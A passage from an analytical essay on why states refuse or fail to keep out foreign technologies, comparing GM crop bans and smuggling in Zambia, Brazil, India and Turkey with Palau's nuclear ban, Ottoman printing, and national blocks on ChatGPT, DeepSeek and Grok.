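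Per person, Palau's Compact was worth far more than the maize Zambia refused. At the average cost of American food aid to the region, about $550 a tonne, the maize was worth roughly $42 million, or $4 for each of Zambia's ten million people. The Compact was worth about $34,000 for each Palauan, or more than $2,000 a year over 15 years. Comparing the two in dollars understates what was at stake in Zambia, where a few dollars' worth of grain could decide whether a child ate, but it shows why other donors could replace the maize and not the Compact money.

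Whether other donors were willing to help also depended on politics. Europeans had reasons to help a government that was refusing GM maize. But in the 1980s the only other states with the money and motive to support a nuclear-free Palau were rivals of the United States, which held the islands partly to keep such rivals out and had written that exclusion into the Compact. With f near zero and A above one-half, P was very large however small q was.

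Zambia also had to hold out for only about eight months, because forecasters expected a better harvest in April 2003. Palau had almost no industry and could expect to need support for decades. Zambia's refusal is therefore weak evidence that a state could refuse aid indefinitely.

The legally weaker of the two rules held up better. Zambia's refusal began as a government announcement that ministers could have quickly reversed, and it lasted. Palau had one of the most firmly entrenched bans anywhere, yet it lost most of what the ban was meant to secure. Entrenchment won Palau better terms and delayed the Compact, which would otherwise probably have taken effect in the mid-1980s. But it did nothing to reduce P, and a majority that wanted the money was always going to look for another way to change the rule.

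Two cases are not enough to separate these causes, because all of them favoured Zambia. The United States also had different stakes in the two countries. It wanted military rights in Palau for half a century, whereas in Zambia it wanted to place a shipment and win an argument with Europe. The end of the Cold War may also have helped the Compact pass, by making nuclear-armed visits less likely and the ban seem less urgent. That would reflect a fall in H rather than the influence of aid.

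### Aid with conditions on data

Aid now also comes with conditions on digital matters. In December 2025 Kenya signed a five-year health agreement with the United States, the first in a series of agreements between governments that replaced grants through aid organisations. The United States promised up to $1.6 billion, Kenya promised to raise its own health spending, and the two agreed to share health data. About a week later Kenya's High Court suspended the data-sharing provisions while it heard a challenge from a consumer group, which argued that they endangered patients' privacy.

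The Kenyan dispute is about data, not AI, but health records are among the things AI developers most want. Kenya is in a weak position on the factors that separated Zambia from Palau. Patients need HIV medicine every day for life, so a good harvest cannot end the need as it can end a food shortage, and the United States has spent more on HIV treatment in Africa than any other donor. But the court order gives the government a reason for refusing that it can tell the donor is out of its hands, which Mwanawasa did not have.

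Milling may be the more useful precedent for a government that wants a donor's programme without the technology that comes with it. Zimbabwe and Mozambique accepted the maize once it was milled, so that people could eat it but not plant it. A health ministry could likewise accept a donated AI tool on condition that it runs on local computers and sends no patient records abroad. Someone would have to pay to adapt the tool, as WFP and others paid to mill the maize, and a donor that cares more about getting the records than about keeping the clinics running would have little reason to agree.

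## Smuggling and other ways round a ban

A government can withstand foreign pressure, but its own residents can still undo its ban. In the late 1990s, soya farmers in southern Brazil began sowing GM seed smuggled from Argentina, where it was legal, although Brazilian courts had blocked it. By 2003 they were growing so much of it that the federal government, though no ally, donor or trade panel forced it to, legalised the harvest, then the next planting, and in 2005 the crop itself.

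New Zealand and Palau never had this problem, because nobody can smuggle in a warship.

### What makes a technology easy to smuggle

A ban is easiest to get round when the technology is small enough to hide, makes copies of itself, personally benefits its user, and is legal in a neighbouring country.

The biggest obstacle to border control is that some technologies can be copied after they enter the country. A hectare of soya takes about 60 kg of seed and yields about 2,400 kg of beans, which a farmer can sow again. If growers keep a quarter of each harvest as seed, one smuggled tonne sows 17 hectares in the first season, 170 in the second and about 1.7 million in the sixth. Border guards who stop nineteen lorries out of twenty delay this by less than a season and a half. Hybrid seed, which breeders make by crossing two different parent lines, is easier to control. Its offspring yield less,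 so growers have to go back to a supplier every year, and the state can monitor that supplier.

| Technology | Easy to hide | Copies itself | Who gains from breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM soya | Yes, it looks like ordinary seed | Yes, and saved seed yields as well | The farmer |
| GM hybrid cotton | Yes | Poorly, because saved seed yields less | The farmer and the seed dealer |
| A foreign AI chatbot | Partly, because every use crosses the border | No, the company runs it | The user |
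| An open-weight AI model | Yes, it is a file | Yes, perfectly | The user |
| A nuclear-armed warship | No | No | Nobody in the host country |

Punishment deters smuggling only while few people are doing it. Roughly, a grower breaks the ban when

b > q × F

where b is the extra profit from the banned seed, F is the fine and q is the chance of paying it. If officials can prosecute K growers a year and n growers are breaking the ban, q is K/n, and the ban deters people only while n is below K × F / b. Take K = 500, F = $10,000 and b = $500. The threshold is 10,000 growers. Below it, each one faces more than a 5% chance of a fine and would do better to obey. Above it, breaking the ban pays, and every new grower makes the others safer.

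As the number of illegal growers rises, the penalty that ministers are willing to impose falls, because growers and their neighbours vote. Eventually ministers cannot risk punishing the growers, and changing the law becomes easier than enforcing it. Peru's environment ministry had reached this point in the Piura valley when it ruled out penalties for growers of "pato" maize. A state that wants to keep its ban should act before then. In 2019 officials in the Indian state of Haryana found GM aubergine, which neighbouring Bangladesh allows and India does not, on one farm. They destroyed the crop, which was easy because only one farmer stood to lose by it.

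### Unapproved cotton in Gujarat

Bt cotton carries a gene from a soil bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis*, that makes the plant poisonous to bollworms, the caterpillars that do much of the damage to Indian cotton. In 2001 the Indian seed company Mahyco and the American company Monsanto were testing it in India, and in June the regulator asked them for another year of trials. That autumn bollworms badly damaged cotton in the western state of Gujarat, but a hybrid called Navbharat 151 was barely affected. Mahyco tested the plants and found Monsanto's gene in them.

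A small local company, Navbharat Seeds, had sold the hybrid without declaring the gene. The crop covered an estimated 10,000 hectares. In October 2001 the regulator ordered Gujarat to uproot and burn it. The state did little to obey, since farmers had already picked much of the cotton and had done well from it in a terrible year. On 26 March 2002 the regulator approved three of Mahyco's own Bt hybrids.

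The discovery of the illegal crop may have brought the approval forward without changing the result, since trials had been under way for years and the regulator had only postponed its decision. Most of the growers had not defied anybody, because they had bought what they took to be an ordinary hybrid that did unusually well.

The years after the approval are better evidence about smuggling. Legal seed was expensive, and dealers sold cheaper, unapproved descendants of Navbharat 151 to farmers who now knew what they were buying. *Taking Monsanto to court* (Peschard and Randeria, 2020) reports that Monsanto's royalties made up 75% of the price of a legal packet from 2002 to 2006, although the company held no Indian patent on this first version. For the first few seasons, the unapproved seed probably covered more land than the approved hybrids. By ISAAA's count, the approved area grew from 50,000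 hectares in 2002 to 500,000 in 2004. Farmers moved to legal seed after 2006, when state governments forced the price down and the regulator had cleared many more hybrids. By the early 2010s, Bt cotton covered more than 90% of India's cotton land.

So legalising a smuggled technology does not end the smuggling if the legal version costs much more.

### Soya in southern Brazil

The Brazilian soya tolerates glyphosate, the weedkiller that Monsanto sold as Roundup, so a farmer can spray a whole field and kill everything except the crop. The seed, which Monsanto sold as Roundup Ready, had all four properties that make smuggling easy. Growers in the border state of Rio Grande do Sul also shared relatives, machinery dealers and grain merchants with growers in Argentina.

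| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Argentina approves Roundup Ready soya |
| 1998–99 | Brazil's biosafety commission clears it, but a consumer group wins court orders that stop its sale |
| 1999–2002 | Smuggled and saved seed spreads through Rio Grande do Sul |
| March 2003 | The federal government lets farmers sell the illegal harvest |
| September 2003 | It lets them sow seed they have saved, if they sign a declaration |
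| October 2004 | It renews the permission for another season |
| March 2005 | A new biosafety law makes the crop permanently legal |

The government that took these steps was led by Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of the Workers' Party, who had opposed GM crops in the 2002 election campaign. When it took office in January 2003, several million tonnes of illegal soya, most of it in one state, were a few weeks from harvest. Destroying the crop would have ruined tens of thousands of farmers and cost Brazil export earnings in a year of financial strain. The first permission was meant to cover only that harvest. But farmers had kept some of the illegal beans for seed, and by September the government faced the same choice again.

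Nobody knows exactly how much land the illegal crop covered, because the growers had been breaking the law. ISAAA's figures for Brazil are 3 million hectares in 2003, 5 million in 2004 and 9.4 million in 2005. Friends of the Earth International's *Who benefits from GM crops?* (2007) warns that ISAAA takes money from biotechnology companies and has admitted getting most of its data on developing countries "through informal contacts". The group also found that ISAAA's figures for the United States, which others could check, were 2% to 9% above the official ones. Even an error several times as large would not change the conclusion that the ban had collapsed in Rio Grande do Sul, because 2 million hectares of illegal crop would be half of the state's roughly 4 million hectares of soya.

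Another explanation is that Brazil's growers were organised as well as numerous. Yagci's *Managing the Agricultural Biotechnology Revolution* (2016) compared Argentina, Brazil, India and Turkey and found that opponents of GM crops can influence policy where the producers who want them are fragmented. Where the producers are strong, the same opponents are more useful in bargaining down what seed companies charge. On this view, Brazil's ban fell because its soya farmers were powerful, and smuggling was only how they used that power. Turkey, which banned GM planting by law in 2010, fits both explanations, since its farm lobbies were weaker on the question and it had no neighbour with large fields of legal GM crops. Four countries are too few to separate the two explanations. They also overlap, because smuggling gave Brazil's growers a crop to defend, which made them harder to put off than a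 lobby asking for permission to plant.

The illegal crop was also easy to detect, because soya has to pass through grain elevators, crushing mills and ports, where a cheap test reveals the gene. Once the beans reached the elevators, officials had to either seize them or let them through.

### Whether the seeds escaped the companies too

*Stealth Seeds* (Herring, 2007) describes how GM seeds in India and Brazil spread beyond the reach of both the institutions that protect the environment and health and those that protect the seed companies' property. Farmers and small dealers saved, crossed, repackaged and sold the seed in what the political scientist Ronald Herring calls an "anarchic agrarian capitalism".

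Herring concludes that countries have less capacity to regulate biosafety than most people in international development assume, and that a patent on a seed gives its owner less of a monopoly than either the companies or their critics suppose. Herring also argues that smuggling served poor farmers better than the legal ways of spreading the seed, and that this divided the organisations that claim to speak for them, since some had opposed the seeds on the farmers' behalf. Herring expected companies and governments to turn to controls built into the plant, such as the "terminator" gene, which would make saved seed sterile.

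The first conclusion has held up well, but the claim about companies needs more qualification, at least for Brazil. Peschard and Randeria show that Monsanto began collecting money on illegal soya there in 2005 without suing farmers one by one. It paid grain elevators a share to collect the money. Farmers who delivered beans and could not prove that they had bought certified seed lost 2% of the beans' value, or 7.5% for a newer soya introduced in 2013. Brazilian law gives farmers the right to save seed for their own use, but the deduction left that right with little value. Monsanto kept collecting for two and a half years after its Brazilian patent ran out.

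The company could do this because all soya goes through the elevators, which was also why the government could not ignore the illegal crop. India has millions of small cotton growers and no similar point where the whole crop is collected. Suing the growers was politically impossible, so Monsanto earned its money there by licensing the gene to seed companies for use only in hybrids, which gave farmers a reason to buy new seed each season. In both countries the company lost control of its seeds only for a time, but neither government went back to refusing them.

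Whether the smuggling helped the poor is harder to settle. Friends of the Earth International concludes that GM crops brought small farmers no substantial improvement. Farmers' repeat purchases of illegal seed are evidence against this, because the buyers had already seen how it performed. That evidence is weaker for Gujarat in 2001, when buyers did not know about the gene, and it does not reflect losses to anyone other than the grower.

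### The cotton that India has not legalised

Widespread illegal planting has not led India to legalise a second kind of genetically modified cotton, which resists both bollworms and glyphosate. Mahyco had applied for approval but withdrew in 2016, after the government proposed to make companies license their genes to competitors on regulated terms. Farmers got the seed anyway. A government panel estimated that in 2017 it covered about 15% of the cotton area in the main growing states it examined. In June 2019 a farmers' organisation in Maharashtra planted it in public and dared the police to act. The seed industry, which wanted a crackdown and so had reason to overstate sales, said in 2021 that dealers had sold 7.5 million illegal packets, up from 3 million the year before. If a packet sows an acre, that is about 3 million hectares, a quarter of India's cotton.

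Yet by the middle of 2025 the regulator had still not approved it, although Mahyco had revived its application. That is eight years after the panel's survey, compared with five months in Gujarat and about five years in Brazil. The likeliest reasons are these:

- **No approved twin was ready.** A regulator approves a company's application, with its trial data, and cannot approve whatever happens to be growing in the fields. In 2002 Mahyco's hybrids were at the end of their trials, and Brazil's biosafety commission had already cleared the soya in 1998. In India there was nothing to approve from 2016 until Mahyco came back.
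- **The harvest never forces a decision.** Growers sell cotton fibre, which buyers do not test for genes, so officials never face millions of tonnes of visibly illegal goods at a port.
- **The harm is different.** Weedkiller replaces hand-weeding, which is paid work for many poor women in rural India. In 2013 experts appointed by India's Supreme Court advised against herbicide-tolerant crops, and the court has been hearing a case about a GM mustard with the same trait for years.
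- **The opponents are a wide alliance.** Peschard and Randeria found campaigners for farmers' control of seed on the same side as Hindu nationalists, who are close to the governing party, in the fight against Monsanto.

There is little pressure from the growers either, since they already have the seed. Police and agriculture officials raid dealers before the sowing season and mostly leave the farmers alone. This arrangement is unstable in one respect, because farmers who buy fake seed from an illegal dealer have nobody to complain to. But it suits ministers because it offends neither the growers nor the opponents of the seed, who keep their ban on paper. Enforcement has lapsed so far that India's ban is nearly reversed in practice, though the law has not changed.

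### Italy and ChatGPT

A hosted AI service such as ChatGPT runs on the company's computers, so users cannot keep a copy as they could keep a seed. The company or the state has a chance to block the service each time someone uses it, and the company can also be fined.

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, to stop processing Italians' personal data because, it said, the company had no legal basis for collecting it to train its models. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy, and restored access on 28 April after addressing the authority's concerns. People immediately looked for ways round the block. Italian searches for tools that disguise a user's location jumped, and so did use of a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

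In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky measured how losing ChatGPT affected programmers' output. They compared more than 8,000 developers in Italy, Austria and France before and after the order, using records from GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. According to the study's summary, Italian output fell by around 50% for two working days and then recovered.

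The result covers only releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can download, and only developers who listed an employer or other organisation. These developers published a release on about 2.4% of days, and the order cut that by 1.2 percentage points. The study tested four measures of activity for developers with an affiliation and four for those without, and only this one changed significantly. With eight tests, one result at the usual 5% level could easily be chance.

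A year later the same economists replaced the study with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky 2024), which used more than 36,000 developers, added Spain to the comparison group and looked at the four working days on either side of the order. Overall output did not change significantly. Less experienced developers, those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later, became slightly more productive. The share who produced something on a given day rose by about 1.9 percentage points from a base of 23.4%, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced developers resolved fewer issues (the reported bugs and requests that make up routine maintenance), though this result is barely significant even by a lenient test.

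Newcomers may have gained from the block because the ChatGPT of early 2023 often produced faulty code that they could not recognise as faulty, or because it distracted them. The data do not show who was using ChatGPT, so they cannot separate these explanations. Some developers evaded the block, and GitHub's own AI assistant kept running, so the estimates probably understate the effect of losing all AI tools.

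For a government considering a ban today, the study is a poor guide to G, the gain a country forgoes by refusing, because it covers only four days and AI systems now do far more of a programmer's work. It is better evidence about L, the leakage. Employers with something to lose do some of the state's enforcement. Many employers forbid circumvention tools on their own machines, so a ban probably reaches people at work more fully than people at home.

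### Use in countries without access

The largest attempt to measure how much people get round AI restrictions looks at scientific writing. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, and China adds restrictions of its own. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) examines whether scientists in these countries used it less.

Researchers took abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a program to tell the two versions apart by their words. Early versions of ChatGPT overused "delve" and "intricate", for example. The researchers ran the program on preprints, papers that scientists post online before a journal has accepted them. By August 2023 it flagged 22.29% of preprints from China and 11.07% of those from countries with access to ChatGPT. The gap appeared before the Chinese company Baidu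 opened its own chatbot to the public at the end of that month.

The method infers ChatGPT use from vocabulary, and it flagged between 2% and 4.5% of abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, nearly all of them false alarms. It detects only the polishing of abstracts, so it misses researchers who use ChatGPT for code or data analysis but write the abstract unaided. Scientists who write English as a foreign language have the most to gain from polishing. To allow for this, the study compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and still found use 2.2 percentage points higher in those without access. But more than 80% of the preprints from countries without access were Chinese, so this is close to a comparison of China with everyone else.

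The finding also depends on timing. In the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, when it had no serious rival, use was no higher in countries without access, and on one of the servers it was slightly lower. People may have needed a few months to find a way to get access.

The study's numbers cannot establish its conclusion that restrictions did not reduce use, because nobody can observe how much Chinese scientists would have used ChatGPT with open access. If their use would have reached 30%, the restrictions still stopped a quarter of it, for a leakage of about 0.75. The restrictions did clearly fail to keep the technology out, and use spread well beyond laboratories. Hong Kong Free Press' *China's students leap Great Firewall to get homework help from ChatGPT* (2023) described pupils as young as eleven using it for their schoolwork.

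OpenAI responded in July 2024 by tightening its blocking of automated traffic from unsupported countries, which fits Herring's forecast about built-in controls. A seed company has to alter a plant to do anything similar, whereas an AI company that runs its own model can change who has access at any time. But the company enforces the restriction for its own reasons, and a government that relies on it can keep refusing the technology only as long as the company agrees.

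### Blocking Grok to win terms

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. Around the turn of 2026, users were using it to turn ordinary photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (Berry, 2026) reported that Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block it. The Philippines followed within a week.

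| State | Block began | Access returned | What the company undertook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January 2026 | From 1 February, on conditions | A written commitment to concrete steps against abuse |
| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | Extra "preventive and security measures", with no public details |
| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January | No image manipulation, and no pornographic content in the local version |

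All three governments said from the start that the blocks were temporary and set conditions for lifting them (Trajano, 2026, *Grok*). They could act within days because they used existing powers, which they had already applied to pornography, gambling and illegal sales. In the Philippines, the telecoms regulator blocked the app within 24 hours of the request, according to DZRH's *CICC lifts ban on Grok AI after xAI commits to safety reforms*. Each block ended on the terms its government had set, so lifting it doesn't count as a reversal.

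The blocks were far from complete. According to early press reports, Grok was still answering some users in Malaysia and Indonesia, and Malaysia's order covered the Grok application on X but not X itself. The regulators announced no estimate of how many people got round the blocks.

For their purpose this may have mattered little. A company gives way to a block when

(1 − L) × V × T + S > C

where V is what a complete block would cost it per week, T is how many weeks it expects the block to last, S is the cost of other governments copying the idea, and C is the cost of doing what the government asks. Take V = 1, T = 10 and S = 0. If 40% of users get round the block, the company still loses 6, which is enough to move it if C is 5. The same leakage would ruin a ban meant to protect residents by keeping the product out. A ban would not have protected Malaysians very well in any case, because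 somebody abroad could still make a fake image of a Malaysian. Only a change in the product could stop that, so it made sense to bargain over the product.

It is uncertain how much the three governments won by themselves. DW reported that California and Britain had opened investigations and that the European Commission had criticised the company. On 14 January, before the Philippine block began, X announced worldwide limits on editing pictures of real people. Meeting the three governments' demands therefore required little extra from the company by then, because it had to make most of the changes anyway. The Philippines seems to have obtained something more, since xAI promised to remove pornographic content completely from the version offered there. Reuters' *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026) quotes the cybercrime agency as saying Grok would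 "no longer use any content manipulation", which is broader than the worldwide limits.

Malaysia, the Philippines and Indonesia differed in how they checked X's promise of safeguards when they lifted their blocks on Grok. A Philippine official said the agency had examined the safeguards and was satisfied, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026). Malaysia's regulator relied on X's confirmation that the measures were in place, as Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) reported. Indonesia kept the most leverage. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) quotes a ministry official calling the commitment "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process".

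The American government quarrelled publicly with Britain over Grok, although Britain had only threatened a ban. Malaysia blocked Grok for twelve days and went unpunished, although three months earlier it had signed a trade agreement that forbids discrimination against American digital services. The block was short and was a response to images of abused children, so it was a poor case for Washington to contest. A permanent ban on an American chatbot might still be punished.

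### Models that anyone can download

This kind of bargain does not work for open-weight models, because once a developer has released the files, copies sit on computers in many countries and the developer cannot withdraw or change them. If Grok's image tool had been a downloadable file, xAI could not have promised the Philippines anything about the copies already in use there.

In January 2025, the Italian authority that had stopped ChatGPT ordered a block on the chatbot of DeepSeek, a Chinese company. OpenAI had answered the authority's objections within a month, but DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from the Italian app stores, though Italian firms could still run the underlying model themselves or rent it from an American cloud company, because DeepSeek had published it ten days before the order under a licence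 that lets anyone use it.

DeepSeek has also filled gaps that American companies left. In January 2026 Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek had more than half of the chatbot market in Belarus, about half in Cuba and over two-fifths in Russia, all places where OpenAI offers no service. Microsoft sells a competing product and had to estimate from partial data. These countries had not refused AI, and using DeepSeek there breaks no local ban, so the figures are not direct evidence of smuggling. But they suggest that a state that blocks only American chatbots will mostly change which chatbot its people use.

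Copied AI models are easier for a refusing state to deal with than smuggled soya seed, for two reasons. Large models need expensive chips to run, so a business serving many users from a banned model is easier to find than a student running a small one at home. Limits on hosting, or on use in schools and public offices, can therefore restrict use more than a ban on downloads. Copied models also go out of date. Saved soya seed grows as well next season as this one, but newer models overtake a downloaded one, so users who want the best have to keep getting newer ones, much as cotton growers have to keep getting fresh hybrid seed. This gives a government repeated chances to make access harder, but it doesn't help against harms that an old model can already do.

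## The interests of elites

Smuggling ended Brazil's ban on GM soya partly because the growers who broke it were well organised. Farmers around Adana, in southern Turkey, also wanted GM maize and cotton seed, and their union asked the government for it. In 2010 the Turkish parliament instead banned the planting of all GM crops, with prison terms of up to twelve years, and the opposition mainly complained that the law was too lax.

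A common explanation for such results is elite interests, meaning what the groups that can influence the government's decision stand to gain or lose. An elite in this sense need not be rich. It may be a single official with authority over the decision, and a million cotton farmers may have too little influence to qualify.

Elite interests are easy to confuse with public opinion and expert judgement, and Yagci describes all three at work in Turkey. Public opinion was largely against GM food, with 64% of people in a 2004 survey saying they would not buy it. The expert judgement came from a panel advising the state planning office, which concluded in 2000 that scientists could not yet determine the risks precisely and recommended caution. The food industry had a financial interest, and fought limits on imported ingredients because they raised its costs, by about $1 billion according to a study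 it sponsored. One way to tell interests from expert judgement is to ask whether a group would change its position because of a new price or because of new evidence. But a group can have mixed motives. The planning panel's members also distrusted the foreign companies that owned the technology and wanted Turkey to develop its own GM crops.

### Rulers who fear losing power

In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), the economists Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a ruler may keep out a technology that would make the country richer, and so raise tax revenue, because it can also strengthen the ruler's rivals. It may enrich a competing group or cause unrest where the army does not expect it. They call this the political replacement effect.

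In their account, elites resist a technology when it threatens their power rather than their income. A group that loses money but stays in power can recover its losses by taxing the winners. British landowners supported industrialisation although it lowered the value of their land, and they kept their political position.

A stripped-down version of the argument is that a ruler adopts the technology when

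a × (1 − r₁) > 1 − r₀

where a is how many times larger the ruler's income would be with the technology, r₀ is the chance of losing power without it, and r₁ is the chance of losing power with it. The table uses invented numbers and sets a at 1.1.

| Ruler | r₀ | r₁ | Value of refusing | Value of adopting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very secure | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 1.07 | Adopts |
| In control but nervous | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.77 | Refuses |
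| Fiercely contested | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Adopts |

A secure ruler can accept a little extra risk of losing power. A ruler whose hold on power is contested faces rivals who would adopt the technology themselves, so refusing it makes defeat more likely. Only a ruler between these two, who has a lot of power and a real fear of losing it, does better by refusing.

Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why industry spread unevenly in nineteenth-century Europe. On an index that sets Britain in 1900 at 100, industrial output per person in 1913 was 85 in Germany, 32 in Austria-Hungary and 20 in Russia. They describe the German aristocracy as secure and the Austrian and Russian monarchies as fearful, and quote the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron on Austrian officials who saw railways as "carriers of the dreaded revolution". The output figures fit their explanation, but their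 classification of the ruling classes is debatable. Berlin and Vienna both had revolutions in 1848, and knowing that a ruling class allowed factories makes it easier to call that class secure.

They also predict that rulers refuse more often when holding office is very lucrative, and less often when a foreign enemy is near. Russia's attitude to industry changed after it lost the Crimean War. A foreign threat also raised p, the estimated chance of war, in Finland's decision about landmines.

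### Printing in Arabic script

Ottoman printing is the most famous case of rulers apparently keeping out a useful technology. By 1480, thirty years after Gutenberg introduced his press, more than 110 presses were running in western Europe. Jewish printers opened a press in Istanbul in 1493 and Armenian printers followed in the 1560s, each printing in their own alphabet. But Ottoman Turkish was written in Arabic letters, and the first press licensed to print it opened only in the 1720s. Sultan Ahmed III licensed İbrahim Müteferrika to run it in 1726 or 1727, depending on the historian, and its first book appeared in 1729.

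In *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010) argue that the Ottoman Empire was slow to adopt printing because the sultan relied on religious scholars for legitimacy. People paid taxes more readily if they thought he had a right to rule, and the scholars told them so in sermons and legal opinions. One sixteenth-century chief jurist ruled that the tithe, literally a tenth, could lawfully rise to half of the crop. The scholars' authority rested on teaching pupils in person, and cheap books would have let people learn without them.

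In their model, the ruler's revenue is proportional to

θ × e^(γθ)

Here θ is how freely people may use the technology, from 1 for a complete ban to some maximum for no limits, and γ is the effect of that use on the ruler's legitimacy. The ruler gets the most revenue by setting no limits if γ is positive or slightly negative, and by banning the technology if γ is below −1. For values of γ in between, the ruler does best by allowing use up to θ = −1/γ. Suppose the maximum θ is 2 and γ is −0.8. Revenue is then 0.45 under a ban, 0.40 with no limits and 0.46 at θ = 1.25, so the ruler permits a few uses and forbids the rest.

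Three facts fit this account well. The Ottomans took up firearms within decades of meeting them in the 1380s. That is easier to explain if guns helped the sultan collect taxes than if the Ottomans generally disliked foreign inventions. The sultans allowed printing in Hebrew and Armenian, which posed no threat to Muslim scholars. By the eighteenth century the scholars had lost standing. Half of the 58 chief jurists appointed between 1708 and 1839 came from eleven families, and provincial notables had become another source of support for the sultan.

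#### Whether there was a ban

Many histories mention Ottoman edicts against printing from 1485 and 1515, the second threatening printers with death, but no copy of either has been found. Coşgel and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553. They infer a restriction from the absence of earlier printed books and from the wording of Müteferrika's permit, which promised that printing would not "again be hidden". Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023) quotes the historian Kathryn Schwartz, who argues that the surviving sources do not support the story of a ban. She thinks the story grew out of early modern European scholars' attempts to explain why the Ottomans did not print. If she is right, the Ottomans may not have refused printing before the 1720s.

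Low demand is the main rival explanation. Historians put Ottoman literacy at 2–3% even around 1800, and printers published only 33 books in Ottoman Turkish in the eighteenth century. According to *The Order and Disorder of Communication*, copying by hand dominated until the late nineteenth century. Coşgel and colleagues reply that literacy in Europe was also low when printing began, yet people bought bibles in huge numbers, so even a small Ottoman market would have added to the sultan's revenue.

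The 33 books are limited evidence for either side. Müteferrika's exclusive licence did not cover books on Islamic subjects, which would probably have sold best. After the government lifted that exclusion in 1802 and later expanded its own printing, output grew fast. In the decade after 1831, Ottoman presses published 278 books, of which only 22% were religious. So there was a market for secular books by then, but this was a century later and the state was a large customer.

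Religious scholars also look less hostile to printing in recent research than in older accounts. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran, 2023) shows that the legal opinion permitting Müteferrika's press appointed three judges to check the press's texts. Chief judges revived the press after his death, and a professor from a religious college directed the new imperial press of 1797. All this happened after the permit, so it cannot show what scholars wanted in 1500. But it suggests that a group that might lose from a technology will sometimes accept a well-placed job in it.

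Sabev's simpler explanation, in *Waiting for Müteferrika*, is that the delay lasted mainly because no capable printer whom the authorities trusted had come forward. The best-documented refusal is therefore the exclusion of religious books, which lasted about 75 years and protected the subject on which the scholars' authority depended. The legitimacy theory explains that restriction well, but it is much less certain that it also explains the previous 250 years.

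### Turkey's ban and three countries without one

GM crops are a better test because researchers can interview the people involved, as Yagci did in Turkey, Brazil and Argentina. In 1998, American companies applied to test GM cotton, maize and potatoes in Turkey. The agriculture ministry gave the matter to its research directorate. Vehbi Eser, a plant breeder in a mid-level post there, knew more about it than almost anyone else in the government, and he was sceptical of the crops and the companies.

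The trials ended in 2000, and farmers never learned the results. A little-noticed working paper later reported that insect-resistant maize had yielded 30–35% more than ordinary hybrids. According to its calculations, farmers could end up earning less if the bigger harvest cut the price of maize by about 30%.

Campaigners brought the issue to the public in 2004 by touring the country with a giant inflatable "monster tomato". Vegetable sales collapsed, and angry growers burned an effigy of a football commentator who had been warning people about what they ate. By then almost every group with money at stake was on the defensive:

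- Food manufacturers wanted cheap imported soya and maize. They won a system of case-by-case import permits but did not care what Turkish farmers grew, and one of their leaders told Yagci that they would not "stick our neck out".
- The Adana farmers' union wanted insect-resistant seed. It attended the ministry's meetings and lost the argument.
- The national farmers' chamber, which the state had created and helped to fund, took no clear position.
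- Turkish seed companies stood to gain from the ban, because GM maize would have beaten their own hybrids. But Eser recalled having to convince them of this.

Interests alone don't easily explain the seed companies' role. The ban benefited these domestic companies, but an official who already wanted it helped them see that it was in their interest, whereas in lobbying, companies usually try to persuade officials.

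India's cotton farmers were scattered and politically weak, much like Turkey's, but India approved GM cotton in 2002. Yagci attributes the difference to the opponents' arguments. Turkish campaigners argued that the crops were unsafe, so the government could do little to satisfy them short of a ban. Indian campaigners focused on what farmers would pay for the seed and who would control it, and a government can address those complaints by approving the crop and regulating its price.

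Price had also been the main obstacle for Indian officials. When Monsanto offered its cotton technology to the government in the early 1990s, it asked for 600 million rupees, then lowered its price to about half that. One of the scientists involved thought India could develop the technology itself for less than 30 million, and the government turned the offer down in 1993. A few years later the government let an Indian seed company, Mahyco, import the same trait. Monsanto then bought a share in Mahyco, so the technology now had a domestic owner with access to Indian regulators.

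| State | Who stood to gain from GM crops | Who stood to gain from keeping them out | Who had access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Large maize and cotton farmers | Domestic seed companies | Ministry researchers, then campaigners | Planting banned in 2010 |
| India | Cotton farmers, Mahyco | Public cotton researchers, at first | Government scientists, then Mahyco | Cotton allowed, food crops not |
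| Argentina | Soya exporters | No organised producers | Technical regulators and large farmers | Allowed from 1996 |
| Brazil | Soya growers | Sellers of GM-free soya | Consumer groups through the courts, then growers | Allowed by 2005 |

Argentina and Brazil both had strong farm sectors, and neither kept GM crops out, but they differed in who received the profits. Argentine farmers can replant GM seed freely, and the government tolerates this partly because it taxes their exports heavily. In Brazil, campaigners fought over safety and had little contact with farmers, who then faced Monsanto's fees alone.

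Yagci's two factors, the strength of the farmers and the arguments of the opponents, give four possible combinations. Each of the four countries represents a different one, so none of the combinations can be checked against a second case.

### Kenya and the outside influences

An earlier comparison, Paarlberg's *The Politics of Precaution* (2001), found that, of Kenya, Brazil, India and China, only China had officially approved commercial planting of GM crops. Paarlberg attributed the other three countries' caution less to scientific evidence than to pressure from international campaign groups and donors, sometimes against the wishes of local farmers. China's approval fits an account based on access, because a state research institute had developed some of the country's GM cotton, so the government was partly judging its own product.

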